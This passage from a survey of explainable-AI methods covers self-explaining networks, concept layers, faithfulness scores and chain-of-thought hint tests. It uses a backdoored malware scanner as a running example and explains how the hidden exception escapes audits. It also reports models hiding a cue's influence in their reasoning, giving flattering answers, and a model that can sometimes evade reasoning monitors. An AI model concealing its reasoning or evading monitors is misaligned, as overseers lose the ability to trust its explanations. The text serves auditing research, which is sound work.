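3. Otherwise, pass it.

In both versions the mark is as easy to see as the macro. It disappears from averages because so few files carry it, but a weight or rule in a finished model stays the same however rare the inputs it applies to.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, should use self-explaining models. She says a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary. She also denies that simple models are usually less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. One of her examples is a rule list that she reports is about as accurate as COMPAS at the same task. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone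 with more than three. The list may still be unfair, since it treats young men differently from young women, but anyone who reads it can see this difference.

One of the two main replies to Rudin concerns accuracy. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that competitive performance often needs a more flexible model. On COMPAS data, its network reached an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. This is weak evidence against Rudin, because logistic regression is only one interpretable model. The paper also describes the labels in this data as COMPAS's own risk scores, so the network may just have been better at imitating COMPAS. The reply is much stronger for images, text and raw bytes, where short rule lists are much less accurate than neural networks.

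A readable rule can also be built from features that mean nothing to a person. For example, a rule about the brightness of the 312th pixel is short but explains nothing. The usual solution is to state the rules in terms of higher-level features, but something must then compute those features from the raw input.

That step can hide the scanner's exception. Suppose a parser checks whether a file has an obfuscated script, but reports "no script" whenever the file contains the odd string. The scanner's rule can then be "flag a file if it has a macro and a script", which contains no exception. Because the parser reports $s(1-r)$ instead of $s$, the scanner still treats every file as before, but an auditor who reads only the rule will approve it.

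### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

A concept bottleneck model has the same two stages, but a neural network takes the place of the parser:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y.$$

The network $\phi$ turns the raw input into scores for a set of named concepts, such as "macro" and "obfuscated script". A second function $\psi$, often a weighted sum, predicts the output from those scores alone. Training requires labels for the concepts and the output, and penalises errors in both.

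The second stage is as readable as any linear model, but a concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Training rewards correct outputs, so a model may learn to encode gender in its "sports" score if that improves predictions. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of failure. The explanation "sports contributed 0.8" may correctly predict what happens to the output when someone changes the sports score, but it is still misleading because a reader will think it is only about sports. For a fairness auditor, this is perhaps the worst way for such a model to fail, because the model is using a protected attribute that the explanation doesn't name.

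Prototype networks learn a set of typical examples and classify an input by its distance from each one, so they don't need named concepts. Their explanations take the form "this looks like that". A network that recognises handwritten digits might classify an image as a 7 because it is close to two learned images of a 7. A person can look at the prototypes and judge whether they are sensible. But the network measures distance in its own internal space, where two images can be close for reasons that nobody can see by comparing them.

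### A linear model whose weights change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to keep the readability of a linear model without its rigidity. Their self-explaining neural network has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight. In an ordinary linear model the weights are the same for every input. Here a neural network computes new ones for each input, and the explanation of an output is the list of $k$ concept values and their $k$ weights. The number of concepts has to be small enough for a person to take in.

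This form alone guarantees very little. Suppose the concepts are the scanner's three raw features, and a file has a macro and a script but no mark. Any weights for the macro and the script that add up to 1 produce the correct score, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 50 and −49. The mark's weight can be anything, because the file doesn't have the mark. These very different explanations are all arithmetically exact. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

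They therefore add a stability regulariser, a penalty during training that makes the weights behave like the weights of a linear model near each input. In a linear model, a concept's weight is the rate at which the output changes with that concept. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output should then equal the weights multiplied by the rates at which the concepts change with the input. The penalty measures the gap:

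$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\|,$$

where $J_h(x)$ is the table of how fast each concept changes with each input feature. Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta$, and a larger $\lambda$ buys more stable weights, possibly at some cost in accuracy.

When the concepts are raw features, the penalty pulls the weights towards the plain gradient. The ideal weights for the flagged file and the single-neuron scanner are therefore 1, 1 and −2, plus a constant of −1. The −2 is again a hint of the exception, but it appears only if the explanation lists the weights, because the mark's contribution to the score, $\theta_i h_i$, is −2 × 0 = 0. An attacker can keep the mark out of these weights in the same way as out of the gradient.

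For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the model learn its own concepts. An autoencoder compresses each image into $k$ numbers, one per concept, and rebuilds the image from them, so that the concepts retain most of the information. A sparsity penalty discourages the concepts from overlapping. They interpret each concept by showing the training images that activate it most strongly. One concept in their digit classifier appears to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. This interpretation is a person's guess from a few examples, much like the labels on a sparse autoencoder's features.

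### What the experiments measured

They set out three requirements for an explanation:

- Explicitness: a person can understand it immediately.
- Faithfulness: its scores reflect how much each feature really matters.
- Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations.

On handwritten digits, a simple dataset, the stability penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the model scored 78.6%, which they consider normal for a network of that size.

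In one of their examples of explicitness, the model mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". That would be a useful clue for a developer.

One test of faithfulness removes features one at a time and checks whether the drops in predicted probability correlate with the explanation's scores. In a self-explaining model that adds up weighted concepts, removing a concept means setting its weight $\theta_i$ to zero. This changes the sum by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the concept's value, so the test is easy for such a model to pass. The test mostly checks the arithmetic of the final step and can't show whether a concept matches its description.

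The stability results are more informative. When they added slight noise to an image of a digit, the classifier's probability changed by no more than 0.0001, yet the explanations from popular post-hoc methods changed visibly. They then searched near each input $x$ for the neighbour $x'$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|},$$

which measures how far the weights move for a given movement in the concepts. For LIME and SHAP, they compared changes in the attributions with changes in the raw input. The self-explaining model was far more stable than the alternatives. They could search for its worst cases directly with gradients but could afford only 40 evaluations per search for LIME. A longer search could only have made LIME look worse.

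However, explanations should be stable only where the model is. The scanner treats two otherwise identical files in opposite ways if only one carries the mark, so a good explanation should change sharply between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also show two people in the COMPAS data who differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. With the penalty, the model gives them consistent explanations. This should reassure a fairness auditor only if the two also get nearly the same score.

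### Exact weights on unreliable concepts

The stability ratio has the change in the concepts in its denominator, so if a tiny change to an image makes the concept values jump, the ratio goes down and the explanation appears more stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found that small changes to an image of a digit could leave the output the same and the weights nearly unchanged while making the concept values resemble those of a different digit.

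Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in a prototype network. Its weights are fixed after training, so by this ratio it is perfectly stable. Yet an altered image of a 2 could be closest to a prototype of a 0 while the network still classified it as a 2. The explanation would then be that the image is a 2 because it looks like a 0. They conclude that the stability requirement should cover the concepts as well as the weights.

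Graph networks classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. Many self-explaining versions return a subgraph as the reason for an output, such as the few atoms that supposedly make a molecule toxic. Developers often present these explanations as faithful by design.

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested explanations by running each network on the explanation alone and then on the rest of the graph, and repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size. In one synthetic dataset, each graph contains either a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes, and the pattern fully determines the label. A prototype-based network called PIGNN+P classified every test graph correctly. But its answer changed for 59% of graphs when it received only its own explanation, compared with 50%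 when it received only a random subgraph. Removing the explanation changed its answer for 1% of graphs, compared with 50% for removing a random subgraph. On this evidence, the network's explanations pointed almost entirely at the wrong part of the graph.

The same network did much better on real molecules, where its answer changed only 7% of the time when it was given just its explanation, compared with 20% for a random subgraph. No model was consistently faithful across the four datasets. On one set of molecules, the explanations from a network called ProtGNN had an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the best possible score, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00, so the result was no evidence that the explanations were faithful. Deletion tests like these are imperfect because a graph with pieces missing may look unlike anything in the training data, but that can't easily explain why random subgraphs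 sometimes did better than the explanations.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but become unfaithful when the software translates them into nodes and edges. The final layer computes its output from the prototypes, but several subgraphs can activate a prototype to a similar degree, and the translation has to pick one. If so, graph models would also be computing an exact sum over concepts whose meaning is unclear. The paper offers the translation step as one possible reason for the unfaithfulness and doesn't test it.

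A subgraph is the wrong format for explaining some rules. For example, if a label depends on whether a graph has more nodes of one type than of another, no small part of the graph explains the label.

### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues, a team at the company Guide Labs, built a concept layer into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. They consider an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

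- Agreement: the attribution correctly predicts what will happen when someone intervenes. If it assigns 2 points of an output's score to a word, removing the word should lower the score by about 2.
- Validity: the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. Otherwise, the change in output may only show how the model reacts to strange inputs.

The first condition requires that $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ not exceed a stated tolerance, where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the attribution predicts and $\Delta$ is the change that occurs. Faithfulness is therefore relative to a particular set of interventions, which an auditor can choose and test. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't aim at either condition. A probe can violate agreement by finding information that the model never uses, and replacing words with zeros can violate validity.

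Under this definition, a model must meet three more conditions to count as inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation, be accurately described, and together account for a stated share of the output.

#### How the layer works

In Steerling-8B, two small networks read the final vector $h$ at each position in the text before the model computes its token scores. One estimates how active each of more than 33,000 named concepts is. The other does the same for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, which the model forms by itself during training. Each concept has its own direction, so the model can add up the active directions to get $\hat{k}$ for the named concepts and $\hat{u}$ for the unnamed ones. A residual $\varepsilon$ covers whatever is left:

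$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Since the last step of the model is linear, the score for token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $W_y$ is the output vector for that token. The first term splits further into one number for each named concept.

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this split is exact, which follows from defining $\varepsilon$ as whatever the other two terms leave out. Any two vectors would satisfy the equation, however meaningless, and so would a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with its error added back. The split's usefulness depends on how much of the score goes through the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues recognise this, warning that a large residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". During training they randomly drop the residual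 so that the model can't rely on it, and they penalise overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

The named concepts need labels, and no existing library was large enough. The team had a language model tag 44 million short passages, merged about 500 million tags into the final list, and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens. The labels apply to whole passages. A concept counts as correctly predicted during training if it is active on at least one of a passage's hidden tokens, so training doesn't check whether it is active on the right one.

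To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's concept scores with the correct labels, which prevents the later layers from using any extra information in the scores. The replacement becomes less frequent as training continues, so some pressure towards leakage remains.

#### How far the two conditions hold

If an auditor raises a concept's activation, say by 0.5, and holds everything else fixed, the token's score changes by exactly the amount the split predicts. The split doesn't explain why the concept was active, because an ordinary transformer produced $h$ and another network extracted the concepts from it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

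If Steerling-8B did the scanner's job, the mark could act through an unnamed concept or the residual, and an unusually large contribution from either would be a warning. The mark could also act before the concept layer, by lowering the activation of a concept such as "malicious code". The split would then correctly show that "malicious code" contributed little, but the auditor would have no hint of the cause, just as with the dishonest parser.

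Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. An input with masked words therefore resembles its training data and satisfies validity. However, the model treats a masked word as unknown rather than absent, so it may infer the word from the surrounding text. If a loan application contains both a street name and a postcode, masking the postcode might change the output little even if the model relies on it.

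The team computes input attributions using integrated gradients, with the mask as the reference input, rather than by masking words one at a time. It describes the path from the mask to the word as made of states that occur in training, but only the two ends do. A blend of 40% of a word and 60% of a mask never occurs in training, so validity doesn't cover most of the path. Masking each word separately would take more computation but would match the team's own definition better.

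#### What it costs

The concept layer increases Steerling-8B's parameter count by about 4%, and Madsen and colleagues expect its share of parameters to fall below 1% in the largest models. To measure the effect on performance, they trained two types of language model with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately, and more of their output passed through concepts instead of the residual.

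On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't show how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in how much training they had. The experiments with and without the concept layer are better evidence that the loss is small. But the interpretability scores are the developer's own measures of how well the layer works, and they don't test whether an outside auditor could use it to find a flaw.

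Steerling-8B uses an opaque network to compute its named concepts, while sparse-weight language models have a more readable network. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and a researcher can sometimes trace the entire path from a word to an output. A connection through which the mark suppresses a flag would be one of a small number of weights. However, the neurons have no names, so somebody still has to work out what each one represents. Removing most of the connections also tends to make a model less capable for the same amount of computing power.

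### Explanations in words

Most language models have neither feature, but nearly all of them can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These explanations are easy to produce and read, and they can mention anything, including considerations that no list of features would contain. But ordinary training doesn't require the text to match the computation that produces the answer.

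Researchers noticed the problem before chatbots became common. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, recount that Camburu and colleagues trained language models in 2018 to write an explanation before answering. A year later, the same group showed that an unimportant change to the prompt could make a model write two explanations that contradicted each other.

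#### The hint test

The standard test today plants a possible influence in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning reveals it. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. See whether the answer changed. If it did, the cue caused the change.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the second run admits that the cue made the difference.

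Because the two prompts differ only in the cue, the tester knows the right explanation without looking inside the model. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to justify an answer they seem to have chosen for other reasons. By 2025, researchers were running similar tests on reasoning models, which write at length before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that what these models write doesn't always reflect their reasoning.

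Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a model's reasoning can mention a cue without saying that the cue affected the answer. Hase and Potts give an example in which a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with her, but gives the opposite answer when she leaves out her opinion. Its printed reasoning mentions her opinion and then argues that eating the donut is a minor matter, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't mention her opinion at all. A checker that looks only for mentions would pass this reasoning, even though a reader couldn't tell from it that her opinion had decided the answer.

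Their own scoring method avoids this problem. A second language model, the monitor, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Comparing this monitor with one that gets the answer but not the reasoning shows how much the reasoning improves the prediction.

Plain accuracy would be a poor summary of the monitor's results. One set of cues changed only 16% of the answers, so a monitor that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead use

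$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of changed answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it does not flag. The monitor that always predicts "no change" has a recall of 0 and therefore a G-mean of 0.

The test counts only influences strong enough to change the answer. If a cue raises the probability of an answer from 60% to 95%, the model will usually give the same answer with and without it. The tester then records no influence and would count reasoning that correctly reported the cue's influence as an error.

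#### Training models to admit the influence

Without special training, the results in 2026 were still poor. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. Bigger models weren't more faithful. Of three models in the Qwen3 family, the largest had a G-mean of 35%, the same as one with about a sixtieth of its parameters. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer didn't help much either.

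Hase and Potts train models to disclose when a cue influenced their answers. When the monitor makes a wrong prediction, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the monitor predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. It also penalises reasoning that attributes an answer to a cue that had no effect. After training, the monitor caught 87% of the changed answers on the same sentence questions and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others.

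Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model generates several versions and training favours the ones that let the monitor predict correctly. The G-mean reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours to get there with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

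The training doesn't stop a model from following cues. In the donut example, the trained model writes an argument that eating the donut was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's view. An auditor might well prefer this because the flaw is now visible, but the user still gets a flattering answer.

Training against a monitor sounds risky, since a model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks innocent. The reward here depends on whether the monitor correctly predicts what the model does without the cue, so hiding a real influence lowers it. This protection extends only to influences that the training includes, and the results outside that range were uneven:

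| Model and type of cue | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, cues not used in training | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues not used in training | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

Some cues point away from an answer, such as a fake code comment that labels an option as incorrect. The training included such cues but still barely helped. Hase and Potts suspect that the models have trouble with negation. This is a problem for security audits because an attacker might add a similar cue, such as the comment "this file is not malware".

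The gains were also much smaller without planted cues. Hase and Potts had a language model write variations on each question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most, and kept those that the monitor model would have answered differently from the model under test. Training improved the monitor's predictions by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. On the other two, the monitor was more accurate when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the answer, by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. So even from the improved reasoning, a reader could learn little about how the model would handle a related question.

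Karvonen and colleagues think this contrast suggests that strong results on hint tests may overstate how faithful a model's explanations are in general. A hint test has one known cue and one expected effect, but in ordinary use nobody knows in advance what might influence the answer. They got broader improvements by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, although training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

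Hint tests also assume that a model isn't trying to conceal anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes, is less likely to include incriminating information, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

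## Scoring whether an explanation is faithful

A hint test has a known answer because the tester planted the cue, but for most models and inputs, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers therefore usually use an attribution or rationale to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, then make the change and check the prediction.

In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicted for $x$. That class stays fixed when the input changes. $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in the set $R$, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest values in an attribution $\phi$.

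### What the common scores test

Some scores treat an attribution as a forecast of how much the model's score will change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual drop. A lower score is better.

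An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. The scanner's flagged file, with a macro and a script but no mark, has Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while the gradients of the single-neuron version are 1, 1 and −2. If the tester removes only the macro or only the script, the score falls by 1. The gradient predicts this drop and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values predict a drop of 1/2 and have an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester always removes both together, the score again falls by 1. The Shapley values predict this drop and have an infidelity of 0, while the gradient predicts a drop of 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

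Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. The tester replaces random sets $S$ of a fixed size with reference values and correlates the actual drops with the predicted ones:

$$\text{Corr}_{S}\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\; \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Big).$$

Doubling every attribution doesn't change this correlation. A high value means that larger attributions go with larger drops, but not that the attributions are the right size.

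Other scores test whether the output depends on the features that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing a rationale, so higher is better:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

For a ranked list of features, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop as the tester replaces more and more of the top features with random values:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x'_k)\big],$$

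where $x'_k$ is the input with the top $k$ features replaced. The deletion curve plots the remaining score $s(x^{\setminus S_k})$ against $k$, and a small area under it is good. Security researchers use a similar test called descriptive accuracy. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top features and measures the absolute change:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\lvert s(x) - s(x')\rvert\big], \quad \text{with noise on } S_k.$$

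PGI counts a rise in the score as much as a fall, whereas a rise counts against the explanation in comprehensiveness and AOPC.

Still other scores test whether the named features are enough to support the output. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

A lower score is better, despite the metric's name. The insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of an image and plots the score as the tester restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area under the curve is good. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula as PGI but adds the noise to every feature outside $S_k$. A low value supports the claim that those features don't matter.

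For the scanner's flagged file, the rationale "macro and script" has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, both perfect, although it omits the exception. Both scores are calculated only by removing features, and this file has no mark to remove. PGU could expose the omission, but only with suitable noise. The average change is 0.5 if the noise switches the mark on half the time, but 0.001 if it draws the mark's value from real files.

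### How two scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model reads three features, A, B and C, and gives these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| B and C | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| A | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 |

Suppose an input has three features, A, B and C, and one explanation names A while another names B. Removing A lowers the model's score by 0.8 and removing B lowers it by only 0.2, so the explanation that names A has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.9 and keeping only B lowers it by 0.3, so the explanation that names B has better sufficiency. Both results are correct, because the score depends heavily on A even though A achieves little alone, while A and C together can nearly replace B, which achieves a lot alone.

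This model is a little odd, because adding C to B lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.2. Shanklin and colleagues prove that reversals don't need such oddities. Their example has four features, and adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three attributions and use the top two features of each as its rationale. Rescaled so that the full input scores 1, the results are:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
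|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each of the three attributions ranks first on one faithfulness metric. The first gives the exact drop in the model's score when the tester removes each feature by itself, but the model scores only 0.05 with just that attribution's top two features. A vendor could publish any of the three and cite a respected metric that ranks it first.

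Researchers have found similar disagreements on real models. Sarpong and Commey describe a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another. Some scores also depended strongly on settings that their inventors hadn't documented. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without a known right answer, most scores allow only a rough comparison of methods. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who judged some of these scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

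Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This makes selective reporting harder, but an auditor with conflicting scores still has to decide which one is relevant to her question.

Even the direction of a score needs checking. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define "fidelity" roughly as

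$$1 - \frac{\lvert f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})\rvert}{\lvert f(x)\rvert}.$$

By the printed formula, a value near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changes the prediction, but they interpret it as a sign that the prediction shifts noticeably. When they removed LIME's top three features from a neural network's inputs, the value was 0.984, an average change of about 1.6%, which they took as evidence that the three features were important.

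For another model, the value stayed at 0.620 whether they removed 3 of the 83 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence, but a model that relied on at most three features would give the same result. Removing random features as a comparison would help distinguish these possibilities. Christiansen and colleagues used random subgraphs for this purpose in their tests of graph networks.

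### Unusual inputs and retraining

Removing features often creates an input unlike anything in the training data. If a tester blacks out a third of a photograph and the model's score falls, the black pixels may be covering useful information, or the model may be reacting badly to a strange image. Such reactions can improve a poor explanation's comprehensiveness score and worsen a good explanation's sufficiency score. The scanner doesn't have this problem, because every combination of its three features is a possible file.

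Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by their attributions.
2. Replace the top pixels, for example the top 10%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, training several times at each level to average out chance differences.

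A large fall in accuracy suggests that the attributions identified informative pixels. The new model was trained on similarly altered images, so these aren't unfamiliar inputs.

But *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset and doesn't directly test what the original model uses. Suppose a lender's model relies entirely on postcode, and income carries the same information. If the tester removes the postcode and retrains, the new model can use income and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give no credit to an explanation that correctly named the postcode. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

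Images contain a lot of redundancy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. For integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Either these methods ranked the pixels badly or the remaining pixels held much the same information as the removed ones. Methods with smooth heatmaps did better, and smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method raised its result to a similar level.

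*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. This is probably because a blurry attribution removes whole patches, while a scattered one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new model can use to fill the gaps. Blurring an attribution can therefore improve its score without adding information about the original model.

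ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, for a total of 120 runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection. An outside auditor usually can't retrain a vendor's model at all.

The developer can avoid retraining later by training the original model on some inputs with parts missing, as Madsen and colleagues did with masked words. They cite earlier work that adds masks when fine-tuning a finished model. Fine-tuning has a milder version of ROAR's drawback, because the result describes the fine-tuned model. An auditor therefore needs the fine-tuned model to be the one in use.

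### Randomising the model

Another test takes less work: it leaves the input alone and changes the model. If an explanation depends on what the model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as heatmaps over an image.

The first check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The second compares the trained network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The researchers trained this second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but on new images it does no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for both networks can't be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

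Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. GradCAM measures gradients at the last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any training. An auditor might find a crisp outline of a bird very plausible as an explanation, although an untrained network would produce nearly the same picture.

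Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After randomisation, people could still make out the bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation between the signed attributions fell to about zero almost immediately. A heatmap that shows only absolute values hides most of this change. With a black reference image, the method also assigns every black pixel an attribution of 0, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the network has learned.

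These two checks can rule out a method but can't show that it is faithful, because a program that printed new random numbers for every model would pass both.

Later work also found that the results depend on the test setup. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agreed that methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, but found that the outcome can depend on how the tester randomises them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of images also matters. It used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each model, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

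The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Its experiment shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. But the earlier maps of ordinary photographs did stay the same, so an auditor should still be wary of the method on images with one main object.

### Planting shortcuts in image models

Researchers can create the known answer that deletion scores lack by planting a rule in the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. The tasks were estimating bone age, detecting knee arthritis and recognising dog breeds. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who hadn't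 reached puberty. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

To confirm that the training had worked, they added each shortcut to images that a model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class. The normal models used for comparison reassigned fewer than 10%.

They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity in which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives some of the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

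| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: shortcut model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged images: shortcut model's map and normal model's map | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tagged images: normal model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that an auditor who already suspects the tag, and has a tagged image, can often see it in the heatmap. The last row shows the risk of false alarms, because the normal model ignores the tag, yet its heatmaps partly highlight it. In the dog task this similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81 for all four attribution methods. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

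The middle row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give her no useful warning. The high similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation fits this conclusion. But the 0.35 for integrated gradients is weak similarity by their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. That difference may not help the auditor, because she has no normal model for comparison and two normal models might differ just as much.

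The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user defines with examples. When they tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. Someone who didn't think to test for the tag couldn't detect it from the results for other concepts.

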